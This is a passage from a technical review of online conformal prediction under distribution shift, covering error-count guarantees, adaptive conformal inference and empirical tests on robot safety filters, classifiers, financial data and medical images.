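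With the strictest settings, κ = 1/2 and b = 1, the error count must stay within half an error of αT. At α = 0.05, the method then typically outputs 18 full sets, uses its calibrated radius once, outputs an empty set and starts again. It ignores the data on 19 of every 20 steps, like the cyclic predictor.

A forced empty set does not serve safety, because the robot would act as if the hall were empty to raise its error count. In an appendix, Gui and colleagues allow different limits on too many and too few errors, and the looser limit determines how fast the cost grows. If the engineers drop the lower limit, the method never forces an empty set, and the cost is of order √T even if the robot may never exceed αT by more than one error. By a random-walk estimate, a robot with an otherwise perfect margin and α = 0.05 would need a full circle on about one in thirty of its first 10,000 steps, and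 less often as the run continued. The extra cost above b = 1/2 therefore comes from also preventing too few errors, which a safety case does not require.

ACI can meet the same two-sided condition with step sizes proportional to t^(−(1−b)), where b is between 0 and 1, but its cost is then of order T^((1+b)/2). Its margin keeps fluctuating around the correct value by about the square root of the step size, and each fluctuation adds to the cost. The proof assumes the density of prediction errors is bounded and stays above some positive value. The table shows how much each cost grows when the run is 100 times longer.

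| b | Allowed deviation after 10,000 steps, κ = 2 | Growth of the least possible cost | Growth of ACI's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,262 errors | 10 times | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 200 errors | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.7 | 32 errors | 25 times | 50 times |
| 1 | 2 errors | 100 times | 100 times |

The condition with b = 0.3 does not make the least possible cost grow any faster, but it is weak. At α = 0.05, it allows 1,762 errors in 10,000 steps instead of 500.

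Gui and colleagues checked these rates in a simulation with 500 runs of 250,000 steps each and α = 0.1. The data were i.i.d. from a known distribution, so they could calculate the departures exactly. The truncated method stayed within its limits at every step of every run. At b = 0.3 the forced sets added almost nothing to its accumulated departures, and at b = 0.5 and 0.7 the amount they added grew at about the predicted rates. ACI accumulated departures faster at all three values of b, even though it started from the correct threshold.

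This simulation contained no shift, to which the truncated method adapts slowly because it gives all past errors equal weight. If the earlier crowd's prediction errors spread from a maximum of 1 metre to 1.5 metres, with α = 0.01, the old margin of 0.99 metres fails on 34% of steps. Once the method has used up its allowance of excess errors, it can use that margin on only about one step in 34 and needs a full circle on the others. This improves only as the new crowd makes up more of the record. ACI moves its margin to the new value after a few extra errors. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep prediction sets informative under drift while guaranteeing the count.

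### Short intervals or few errors

Srinivas studies another difficulty with arbitrary sequences, which is keeping the prediction intervals short. The paper compares their length with that of the shortest fixed interval that, in hindsight, would have missed at most αT of the T outcomes. A method that stays close to this length on every sequence must miss many more than αT outcomes on some of them.

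The proof uses a sequence of outcomes whose spread keeps growing. Suppose the outcomes lie on a ten-metre line and the run starts with four phases of αT steps each. The outcomes are spread evenly over 1 centimetre in the first phase, then over 10 centimetres, 1 metre and 10 metres. During each phase, the outcomes observed so far don't determine whether the spread will keep growing or all later outcomes will fall within 1 millimetre.

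If they fall back, the best fixed interval can leave out the current phase, using up its αT errors, and be a tenth as wide as that phase. A method that covered half of the phase's outcomes must have used intervals averaging at least half the phase's width, which is five times the best length. So a method that always stays below five times the best length has to miss at least half of the outcomes in every phase. If the spread keeps growing, these misses add up to at least 2αT errors.

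With more phases, the number of errors rises further. Let w be the smallest width that matters, as a fraction of the whole range, and let μ be the largest allowed ratio to the best length. The number of errors is then at least of order

αT · log(1/w)/log μ,

up to a maximum of order T. The ratio of logarithms is the number of times one can multiply the smallest width by μ before reaching the full range.

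Srinivas also gives an algorithm that matches this bound. It keeps one interval until that interval has missed more than αT of the outcomes so far. It then finds the shortest interval that has missed at most αT, enlarges it by the factor μ and continues. Each replacement generally multiplies the width, so the number of replacements is limited, and the algorithm makes at most about αT errors between replacements. Because the algorithm is deterministic, an adversary gains nothing by reacting to it.

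A method can do much better on exchangeable sequences, matching the length of the best fixed interval with an error rate only about √(log T/T) above α. But Srinivas proves that no single method is optimal for both exchangeable and arbitrary sequences. For α below 1/4, any method that keeps its average length within μ times the best on every arbitrary sequence must make too many errors on some i.i.d. sequence. Apart from lower-order factors, the excess is αT times the smaller of log(1/w)/log μ and log(1/α).

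Srinivas's algorithm shows how log(1/α) can arise. At step t, it accepts an interval that has missed a fraction αT/t of the past outcomes. On i.i.d. data, the interval will miss about the same fraction of new outcomes, which is far more than α early in the run. Adding these fractions over all T steps gives up to αT(1 + ln(1/α)) errors, ignoring sampling error. For α = 0.01 and T = 10,000, this is about 560 errors instead of 100.

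This is compatible with the result of Gui and colleagues, whose truncated method achieves the optimal order on i.i.d. data and still meets its condition on every sequence, because they put no limit on the size of prediction sets. On a difficult sequence, their method can use full sets as often as necessary, so it does not meet Srinivas's length condition. Srinivas's algorithm avoids long intervals by making several times αT errors, so it fails a strict condition on the error count. For a robot facing arbitrary shift, the engineers can guarantee the number of errors or keep the circles close to the best fixed size, but not both.

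### Drift without an adversary

The conflict comes from allowing any sequence at all. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, assume instead that the data are independent, while their distribution may change over time in ways the method does not know. The probability of the next error then exists, and they can bound how far it strays from α. Their training-conditional regret is

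Σ E | P(correct prediction at step t, given the past data and the method's own random choices) − (1 − α) |.

For a method without random choices, this is the cumulative departure that Gui and colleagues use. The trivial predictors do badly on it. Each full set departs from the target by α and each empty set by 1 − α, for a total of 2α(1 − α)T, or 950 in 10,000 steps at α = 0.05. Choosing between the full and empty sets at random at each step does not help, because the probability is conditional on the result of that choice.

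Liang and colleagues also explain why this measure works better under drift than pinball regret against one fixed margin. If the distribution changes, the best fixed margin for the whole run can be wrong in every period. Small training-conditional regret guarantees that the probability of an error is close to α on most steps, so the expected long-run error rate is also close to α.

Their method divides time into rounds, each three times as long as the one before, and sets each round's margin from the errors in the previous round. After every step, a drift detector checks every stretch of the current round that ends at that step. If the number of errors in any stretch differs too much from the expected number, the method restarts with short rounds.

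If the distribution changes abruptly N times, the regret is at most of order √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. For gradual drift, it is of order √T + K^(1/3)T^(2/3). Here K is the total drift, which is the sum over all steps of the largest change, across all radii, in the probability that the prediction error is below a given radius. Liang and colleagues prove that no method that sets a margin from past prediction errors can achieve a better order in either case. The bounds assume that the predictor was trained on separate data. A second method, for predictors that keep learning, has similar bounds if no single data point can change the predictions much.

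With three abrupt changes in 10,000 steps, the first bound is about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the error probability is off by about 2 percentage points on average. If the crowd changes every 1,000 steps, the average stays near 3 points however long the robot runs, because the robot has to learn a new margin after every change. Errors can also still cluster, since the average can combine long periods of almost exact coverage with short ones in which nearly every prediction is wrong.

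The theorem's constants are very conservative. If the method has not restarted, the round that begins at step 1,093 lasts 2,187 steps. At α = 0.05, even an error on every step of that round would not trigger the detector at the threshold used in the proof, so the robot would keep its bad margin until the next round.

Independence is also a strong assumption for a robot in a crowd. A pedestrian's position depends heavily on where they were a tenth of a second earlier, so the theorem fits separate encounters better than successive steps. If people react to the robot's margin, which depends on earlier encounters, even separate encounters are not independent.

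## Tests of fixed and adaptive guarantees on shifted data

Worst-case bounds don't show how much a guarantee weakens under an ordinary change in conditions. To find out, researchers calibrate a method on one set of data and test it on another, or run an adaptive method through a long record that includes a crisis. The results depend heavily on which error rate they measure and over what period.

### A robot that can decline to act

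*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety filter for robot arms controlled by a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. At each decision, the software adds random noise to the network's proposed movement to produce several candidates, usually eight, and picks the one with the best score. All the candidates may be unsafe, so a second, smaller network estimates the danger of the chosen movement, and the robot does not act if the estimate exceeds a threshold. A movement counts as unsafe mainly when the contact force exceeds a limit derived from expert demonstrations of the same task. Without the filter, 8.6% of movements were unsafe.

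The researchers set the threshold so that the robot would execute an unsafe movement in less than 5%, minus a small correction, of the calibration decisions. With 75 calibration decisions, this allows two unsafe movements. The rule limits unsafe movements as a share of all decisions, but the paper's theorem states a stricter limit of 5% of the movements that the robot executes. If the robot acts on 78% of decisions, 5% of all decisions is 6.4% of the executed ones. The guarantee is marginal, so it has no β.

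Singh and colleagues divided their data into training, calibration and test parts 500 times.

| Change between calibration and test | Median unsafe rate among executed movements | Splits with a rate of at most 5% | Decisions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Next "temperature" level | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Five new objects | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| Different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
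| Noise above the calibrated range | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

They report that the bound held under four shifts, but one of the four passes in their table is the unshifted case, so it held under three. The "temperature" shift is probably a change in the object's starting position. According to *RageVLA* (2026), which uses the same family of simulated tasks, the test suites with these names move the object's starting area along the table.

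The three mild shifts raised the median unsafe rate by 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points. The rate stayed below the 5% limit because it had started at 2.7%, and part of that margin came from the correction for a small calibration sample. With much more calibration data, engineers would set a threshold that kept the rate closer to the limit, and the same shifts might then push it above 5%.

The last row concerns σ, the amount of noise that the software adds to produce candidates. The calibration data covered values of σ from 0.02 to 0.20. The median unsafe rate was 4.4% at 0.20, 5.4% at 0.21, 6.3% at 0.22 and 11.2% at 0.30. At 0.25, the value in the table, the unsafe rate was 8.7%, about the same as with no filter under calibrated noise. The robot also declined to act less often than before the shift, even though its movements had become more dangerous, so an operator who watched only how often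 it declined would not have noticed the problem.

Engineers can avoid this failure because σ is a setting in their own software, but new tasks are harder to avoid. When the researchers trained the danger estimator on seven tasks and tested it on three others, the median unsafe rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. They count the first two as passes, although both are above 5%. All these tests took place in simulation.

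### A classifier with a changed mix of requests

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a genuine certificate under shift, but for text classification, not control. The classifier sorts users' requests by intent and answers only when its confidence score is high enough. An exact binomial test on fresh labelled data certifies that at least 90% of the classifier's answers are correct, with at most a 10% chance that any certificate the test issues is false. Both ε and β are therefore 0.1.

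Out-of-scope requests, which match none of the classifier's intents, made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool. When the researchers raised this share to 30% and kept the old thresholds, precision (the fraction of answers that were correct) fell to 0.753. The resulting error rate of 24.7% was about two and a half times the certified limit.

Because only the mix of requests changed, engineers can correct for this shift by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration examples that have become more common. With the exact weights, precision rose to 0.935, but the classifier answered only 45.5% of requests. With weights estimated from data, it answered 68.7%, but precision was 0.867, still below the target.

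Reweighting does not help if the requests look the same as before but the correct answers have changed. Priye and colleagues simulated this by turning a fraction of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors. With 5% changed, recalibration on new labels restored precision to 0.913, and the classifier answered about half of the requests. With 10% changed, the classifier stopped answering. This was the right response, because an error rate of about 10% even among its most confident answers left no margin below the 10% limit. A monitor that checked a sample of the traffic was too slow to help, detecting a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

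*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found similar problems with engineering data. A reweighted conformal method gave no prediction for up to 76% of points, and the most dangerous shifts were not detectable from the inputs.

Recalibration also takes more data when the system has become worse. In one calculation by Priye and colleagues, with 50 groups of requests and a 10% error limit, each group needs 450 answered examples for an 80% chance of a certificate if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

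### What a two-year average can hide

The first test of ACI on real data used share prices. Gibbs and Candès predicted each day's volatility, defined as the squared daily return, with a standard financial model refitted every day on the last 1,250 trading days. ACI then adjusted the prediction intervals, with a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005. The comparison method kept its level fixed at 10% but used the same refitted model and the same recent errors, so it was not the kind of frozen design that a certificate covers.

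"Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift" examином twelve stocks and indices and shows four in the main text, chosen because the comparison method clearly failed on them. This choice makes the advantage of adaptive conformal inference (ACI) look larger than it was on a typical stock, but ACI also performed well on the other eight, shown in an appendix. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, the comparison method's coverage fell far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected if errors were independent and each had a 10% probability.

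However, the researchers calculated coverage over windows of 500 trading days, or about two years, centered on each date. Even with independent errors, coverage over such a window has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Suppose a method makes ten errors in the worst 20 days of a crisis instead of the expected two. The eight extra errors lower the two-year coverage from 90% to 88.4%, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

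Under the ACI update, an even longer failure can go unnoticed. Starting from a level of 0.1, ACI can make 23 errors in a row, more than a month of trading days, before the level drops below zero and the interval includes every value. If 207 successes follow, the level returns to exactly 0.1. The error rate over those 230 days is exactly 10%, so the average over a 500-day window that contains all of them does not reveal the run of errors. The published curves could not have shown such a failure in 2008, but this is not evidence that one occurred.

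Later tests have checked whether average coverage hides failures under particular conditions. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, used the ACI update to predict the next day's price range for 11 exchange-traded funds and 50 large American stocks. Over 3,520 trading days from 2012 to 2025, coverage was 90.0% in both groups, as intended. On the 156 days that followed a high reading of the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, it was only 75.8% for the funds and 77.6% for the stocks. Because those days make up just 4.4% of the record, a method could have missed on every one of them and still reached 90% overall by covering 94.2% of the other days.

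Han and Lin attribute the failure to the method's memory. It calibrated on the 250 most recent errors, so during a long calm period it discarded the errors from the last crisis. When they reserved part of the memory for errors from earlier turbulent periods, coverage on the high-volatility days rose to 84.8% and 86.2%, with intervals about 30% wider. The VIX reading that signaled high volatility was available a day before the predicted day. A robot that can tell when rush hour has started would likewise know about the change before making its predictions.

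In other market tests, coverage also missed its target in some periods despite a good average. In *Conformal Kelly* (2026), coverage over the whole test period was 74.5%, which passed a preregistered check against a 75% target. But coverage was too low in 2022, when share prices became much more volatile, and too high in the next two years. Using a 95% target and 100-day windows, Liu and colleagues found that one online method's coverage fell below 75% in 2009 and 2015.

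ACI does not always do badly in a crisis. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) compares several methods on the 55 observations from February to April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic hit the markets. A version of ACI covered 90.9% of the observations for both the S&P 500 share index and gold. A conventional volatility model covered 94.5% for the S&P 500 but only 70.9% for gold. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because the sample is small, and ACI's result amounts to five misses for each asset.

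A shorter window makes a sudden failure easier to see but the estimate noisier. Simulation avoids part of this problem because researchers who know the distribution can calculate the true error probability at every step. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) does this with shifts at steps 4,000 and 7,000. After each shift, the error rates of three existing methods rose further above the target in a rolling window than in the average since the start, where thousands of earlier steps diluted the increase. The paper's method kept the rolling rate below the target in every simulation, but its prediction sets were wider than those needed to control only the average since the start.

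Share prices also do not react to a forecaster's intervals the way pedestrians react to a robot, so these tests cannot replace closed-loop trials, in which predictions affect what happens next.

### An average met at the expense of one hospital's images

Errors can also concentrate in one group of cases without any change over time. *Localized Adaptive Risk Control* (Zecchin and Simeone, 2024) calibrated a network that marks tumours in medical images from five public collections. The loss for each image is the fraction of tumour pixels the network leaves unmarked, and the target average loss is 10%. Adaptive risk control, which uses the same update as the rolling risk control of Feldman and colleagues, adjusts a single threshold for all images.

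The researchers calibrated on a stream of 2,098 images in random order, so the data did not drift. The average loss over the stream settled at 10%. They then tested the calibrated network on 50 more images from each collection. It missed 8% of tumour pixels in the easiest collection, CVC-300, and 32% in the hardest, ETIS-LaribPolypDB. The paper's introduction illustrates the problem with two of the sources. The method meets its overall target by doing well on Kvasir at the expense of ETIS-LaribPolypDB.

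The average over all the test images was also above 10%, possibly because the test set weighted the five collections equally, while the stream may not have. If so, the long-run average depended on the mix of images, just as the text classifier's certificate depended on the mix of requests. The overall figure would be of little use to a hospital whose images resemble the hardest collection.

The localized version replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the image. After a large loss, it raises the threshold most for images that resemble the one that caused the loss. In the test, this made the loss rates of the five collections more equal, mainly by marking larger areas in the hardest images. It also brought the overall loss closer to the target.

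Making the thresholds more local weakens the long-run guarantee by adding a constant to the bound on the distance between the average loss and the target. This constant does not shrink with time, and it grows as the thresholds become more local. With the setting used in the experiments, it equals the largest possible loss, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for these tests, even though the average loss did converge to the target. Engineers who know the relevant groups in advance can instead use the group-wise version of ACI, whose long-run guarantee has no such constant.

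A second test, on data with real drift, involved predicting electricity demand in New South Wales over 45,312 time steps. Both versions reached 90% coverage over the long run, and the localized one reduced the error rate at weekends.

### How often a series of certificates is valid

A controller that engineers redesign repeatedly has a series of violation probabilities, one for each design. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*, track how often these are acceptable. If x_t is the design at step t, their aim is

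(1/T) Σ 1{ V(x_t) ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − β,

where the indicator 1{·} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

This is a statement about how often certificates are valid, a third kind besides the single certificate and the long-run error rate. It counts each whole design as either good enough or not. With ε = β = 0.1, as in all their experiments, at least 90% of designs should have a violation probability of at most 10%. The formula doesn't limit the violation probability of the other designs, so if they always failed, the overall error rate could reach 19%.

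At each step, the method draws N_t scenarios from the current distribution, solves the scenario program and evaluates the violation probability of the result. It uses the results so far to estimate how many scenarios determine the design (the problem's complexity), and from that the smallest sample that should meet the target at the next step. For a margin that depends on one scenario, that sample size is 22, since 0.9²² is just below 0.1. Keeping the sample small matters because some planning problems become exponentially harder to solve as scenarios are added.

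Berger and Jungers prove that the sample size eventually stays within one of the ideal number if the distribution and the complexity are both fixed. In simulations of 1,000 steps, a problem with complexity 1 met the 90% target, and one with complexity 20 almost did. Of two other problems whose complexity varies from sample to sample, one met the target and the other fell short.

The paper tests a distribution that changes over time only in simulation. A planner looks for a path between two obstacles that slide back and forth, completing a cycle in about 63 steps. The method gives more weight to recent results, and over 100 steps the violation probability was at most 10% at least 90% of the time. Even if the steps were independent, a frequency of 90% over 100 of them would have a standard error of 3 percentage points. The obstacles also moved smoothly and regularly, so the simulation did not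 test a sudden change.

The missing proof concerns the learned sample size. If engineers know a limit on the complexity and draw fresh i.i.d. scenarios from the current distribution at every step, the ordinary scenario bound applies to each design separately. So on average, at least a fraction 1 − β of the designs are valid, no matter how the distribution changes between steps.

The requirement for those fresh scenarios is harder to meet. The method also needs the violation probability V(x_t) of every design, which the researchers estimated in two of the experiments with 10,000 extra samples per step. A simulator can supply these samples, but a robot in a changing crowd cannot record thousands of independent encounters before the crowd changes again. Engineers who could evaluate V(x_t) that accurately before using a design could reject every design whose violation probability exceeds 10%.

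## Experiments with learned controllers

A prediction is wrong, which is called a miscoverage, when a pedestrian ends up outside the predicted circle. This can harm someone only if the robot is near enough to then violate its safety margin by coming closer than its required clearance, and only some of these violations end in a collision. A collision can also happen without a miscoverage, for example when the robot correctly predicts that people will box it in and finds no way out. A bound on miscoverage therefore limits collisions only if the controller can always stay clear of its prediction sets.

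### Early trials with a drone and recorded pedestrians

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, put ACI inside a motion planner and tested it on a drone avoiding a flying frisbee. The planner predicts several steps ahead and calibrates a separate margin for each step. They set out to keep the safety constraint satisfied with a chosen probability at every moment, but their theorem bounds only the average miscoverage of one-step predictions over the run. It does not cover the margins for later steps, which the drone needs in order to turn in time.

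Lekeufack and colleagues tested their conformal controller, which adjusts the robot's behaviour directly, against a planner that uses ACI. A simulated robot had to cross a crowded scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead videos. The pedestrians' movements were recorded, so they could not react to the robot. With a target error rate of 1%, the ACI planner took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at all three step sizes tried. The conformal controller took 16 to 20 seconds and avoided collisions at three of its four step sizes.

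The ACI robot collided even though it kept a larger average distance from people. Sometimes its prediction sets grew too slowly for it to swerve in time. At other times they grew so large that no path remained, often because of a bad prediction about a distant pedestrian. The robot then stood still and pedestrians walked into it, a problem that Dixit and colleagues also encountered.

The theorem for the conformal controller bounds the average distance to the nearest person, which in this test had to be at least 2 metres. In the one run where this controller hit someone, the average was 3.3 metres, so the run met the target despite the collision.

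### A safety filter with a moving threshold

A robot that steers from camera images may not have the pedestrian positions needed to draw circles around them. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore apply ACI to a learned safety filter. Their simulated cars can follow either a task policy, which heads for the goal and may be unsafe, or a safe policy, which tries to avoid obstacles. A neural network estimates the safety value of each possible action, which is roughly the closest the car will ever come to an obstacle if it takes that action and then drives as safely as possible. A negative value means a collision looks unavoidable. The safe policy picks the action with the highest safety value.

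A simple filter accepts the task policy's action whenever its safety value is at least some fixed number v. This fails if the network overestimates the value, as it may well do in conditions that were missing from its training data. Adaptive conformal filtering measures these overestimates while the car drives and adds a margin for them:

1. The car takes an action with predicted safety value H.
2. The next image shows where the action led. The filter computes a corrected value, R = 0.02·D + 0.98·min(D, W), where D is the distance to the nearest obstacle before the action and W is the learned safety value of the new state.
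3. The overestimate is S = max(H − R, 0). If it exceeds the current margin q, the step counts as an error.
4. The ACI update lowers the working level after an error and raises it otherwise. The new level determines which of the past overestimates becomes the next q.
5. The filter accepts the next task action only if H ≥ q + 0.98·v + 0.02·D, using the latest values. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action.

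If the filter accepts an action and no error follows, R is at least H − q, and therefore at least 0.98·v + 0.02·D. Since R cannot exceed 0.02·D + 0.98·W, the new safety value W is at least v. A task action can therefore lead to a value below v only on a step with an error, and by the ACI proof such steps make up at most a fraction α of all steps in the long run.

Huriot and colleagues also state this bound as a fraction of the task policy's own steps, which does not follow. If the task policy is in control for only half the steps, errors can make up to 2α of its steps.

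The theorem concerns learned safety values and does not bound collisions. It compares the network's estimates before and after an action, and both can be wrong about the real obstacle. Huriot and colleagues call the result a soft safety guarantee rather than a hard one. They add that a negative learned value does not prove that a collision is unavoidable, so an unsafe step may not lead to one.

The first test used a car that moves forward and can only steer, with two obstacles. The network had learned from driving at constant speed with exact steering. In three of the four test conditions, random disturbances changed the speed by up to 100% at each step, shifted the steering by up to a full command, or did both. The target was α = 0.2, with v = 0.1. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps. A step is unsafe if the learned safety value does not stay above v.

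| Condition | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, adaptive | Safe-policy steps, fixed threshold | Safe-policy steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

The adaptive filter had fewer unsafe steps in every condition, and the car always reached its goal the required five times. With both disturbances, however, the advantage was only one step per run. The results were also far better than the theorem guarantees. At α = 0.2, the theorem allows about 120 errors in 600 steps, but an overestimate matters only when the car is close to an obstacle.

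The second test, CarGoal, was harder. It comes from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks for research on safe learning. The car had to use images to steer around fixed obstacles and movable cubes to a goal, which moved each time the car reached it. Huriot and colleagues ran every method 25 times for 1,000 steps.

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Safe-policy steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
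| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.4 | 44.0 | 415.8 | 1.32 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.3 | 40.2 | 420.1 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.2 | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At α = 0.1, the adaptive filter had 86% fewer unsafe steps than the fixed one. The car reached 0.80 goals per run instead of 1.16, or 20 instead of 29 over all 25 runs, and the numbers for other values of α show no clear trend. Most of the lost performance comes from using any filter, since the unfiltered car reached 148 goals.

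The adaptive filter did much better than the fixed one even at α = 0.5, a very loose target. The extra term 0.02·D in its threshold may partly explain this. At the test's setting of v = 0.01, with an obstacle one unit away, the adaptive filter requires a safety value of about 0.03 even when q is zero, three times what the fixed filter requires. The experiment does not separate the effect of this term from that of adaptation.

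A more serious problem is that the learned safety value both controls the filter and defines an unsafe step. If the network misses an obstacle, the filter lets the car drive into it and the table shows no unsafe step. The simulators provided the true distance to the nearest obstacle, which the researchers used in training, so they could also have counted actual collisions, which would have been a stronger test.

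### Errors of different severity

ACI reacts the same way whether a pedestrian ends up one centimetre or one metre outside the circle. Wu, Ong and colleagues call this "severity-blindness" in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026). They argue that a series of severe violations can carry a system away from safety faster than ACI can adapt.

In their method, a function h measures how safe a state is, and the safety constraint is h ≥ 0. A learned model predicts the value of h after each possible action. The controller may choose only actions whose predicted value is at least q, a margin calibrated from past prediction errors. A violation has a cost c between 0 and 1 that depends on how far h falls below zero, and c is 0 if there is no violation. The update replaces the error count with a weighted loss:

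L_t = err_t · (1 + w·c_t), and α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − L_t),

where w is the severity weight. With w = 0, this is ordinary ACI. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and w = 100. A harmless error lowers the level by 0.009, which nine successes make up for. An error that leads to a violation with cost 0.05 has a loss of 6 and lowers the level by 0.059, so the controller stays more cautious for the next 59 successes.

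By the same cancellation as in ACI, the average loss tends to α. The loss is at least err_t and at least w·err_t·c_t. If every violation involves a prediction error, this gives two long-run bounds:

violation rate ≤ α, and average cost ≤ α/w.

The theorem therefore applies to the second event in the chain, the violated margin, and limits both its severity and its frequency. The second bound still allows some violations of the worst possible kind. With α = 0.1 and w = 100, the total cost over 10,000 steps can be about 11, which is enough for 11 of them. The update responds to severity only after a violation occurs, so it cannot prevent the first one.

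Wu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems whose tasks reward the controller for leaving the safe region. In MountainCar, the task is to drive a car in a valley as fast as possible, but the car must stay within limits on speed and position. The table shows results from one random seed and 10,000 steps, with w = 100. Lower task scores are better.

| Rule | Target α | Violation rate | Average cost | Task score (thousandths) |
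|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.00376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.00079 | −1.91 |
| ACI | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.00023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware ACI | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.00007 | −1.88 |

At α = 0.1, the cost-aware rule reduced the violation rate from 5.98% to 1.53%, and both of its bounds held. But the same α makes this rule much more cautious. Its average loss has to be about 0.1, and the severity term accounted for 0.079 of this, so the error rate could be only about 2%. Ordinary ACI at α = 0.01 had fewer violations, a lower average cost and a slightly better task score than the cost-aware rule.

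Violations under the cost-aware rule were also not much milder than under ACI. At α = 0.1, dividing the average cost by the violation rate gives 0.063 per violation for ACI and 0.052 for the cost-aware rule. For ACI at α = 0.01, it gives 0.026. In this test, lowering α would have given engineers fewer and milder violations.

The cost-aware rule has a better guarantee on cost. A violation can cost as much as 1, so ACI at α = 0.01 guarantees only an average cost of at most 0.01, while the cost-aware rule at α = 0.1 guarantees at most 0.001. To match this, ACI would need α = 0.001 and would have to avoid nearly all prediction errors, including harmless ones, which the cost-aware rule can allow more often. The cost-aware rule may also recover faster in some situations. In an excerpt from a simulated oscillator with α = 0.5, it returned to the safe region after one violation, while ACI had ten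 violations in the same period.

### Whether a safe action always exists

Both bounds require that every violation involve a prediction error. This condition holds if the controller always finds an action whose predicted h is at least q, because h can then fall below zero only if the prediction was wrong by more than q. Wu and colleagues assume that such an action exists in every state the system can reach.

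This is a strong assumption. When the level α_t falls below zero, q becomes the largest possible prediction error, so the controller needs an action that would be safe even if its prediction were as wrong as possible. It must have such an action at every step, including just after a violation.

If there is none, the update can move in the wrong direction. Suppose a robot is sliding towards a wall and correctly predicts the crash. Then err_t = 0, so the loss is zero however severe the crash is. The rule counts the step as a success, raises α_t and narrows the margin.

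Wu and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to recovery manoeuvres such as emergency braking or hovering, which keep a safe action available under worst-case uncertainty. Whether a safe action stays available depends on the machine. In their version of MountainCar, commands range from −200 to 200, compared with −1 to 1 in the standard version. The car can therefore change its speed by 0.3 in a single step, six times the speed limit of 0.05, and can correct almost any mistake at the next step.

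A real robot needs time to stop. Engineers can define h to include the braking distance, so that h falls below zero while the robot can still brake, but this requires a reliable model of braking. The cost-aware method is meant to work without such a model. Stopping also does not prevent every collision, because people can keep moving, and the recorded pedestrians walked into a stationary robot.

### Errors that sensors cannot measure

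ACI requires feedback on whether each prediction was right, but some prediction errors never appear in the sensor data. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, study vehicles that continually update a learned model of their own motion. In their example, a neural network predicts the force of the air on a quadcopter in wind. The relevant error, d, is the difference between the true and predicted rates of change of the vehicle's state, such as its acceleration. The vehicle's sensors measure the state, including position, velocity and tilt, but not how fast it is changing.

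The method therefore measures the accumulated effect of the error. It compares the measured change in the state over a recent window with the change the model predicts, and takes the largest mismatch over any part of the window. If the model predicted that the speed would rise by 1 metre per second and it rose by 1.04, the accumulated error is 0.04 metres per second.

The controller needs a limit on d at every moment, and a short, strong gust could have a small accumulated effect. Cherenson and Panagou rule this out by assuming that d changes no faster than a known rate K. Suppose K is 2 metres per second cubed and d reaches 0.4 metres per second squared. It then takes at least 0.2 seconds to disappear, and by that time it has added at least 0.04 metres per second to the accumulated error. In reverse, an accumulated error of at most 0.04 means that d never exceeded 0.4. If the window is long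 enough, the general formula is

largest d ≤ √(2Kq),

where q is the calibrated threshold for the accumulated error.

The planner also needs this limit to hold over its whole planning horizon of ten steps, or half a second in the simulation. The outcome of each prediction is therefore known only ten steps later. The method keeps ten thresholds and staggers them, as its name indicates, by using them in turn, so the outcome of each threshold's last prediction is known before the planner uses that threshold again.

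The theorem covers the chain up to the safety constraint and guarantees that, in the long run, the vehicle stays in its safe region throughout at least a fraction 1 − α of the planning windows. Like the cost-aware method, it assumes that a suitable command always exists, here one that keeps the vehicle safe under every disturbance within the limit. If leaving the safe region means a crash, the flight ends before the long-run guarantee can apply.

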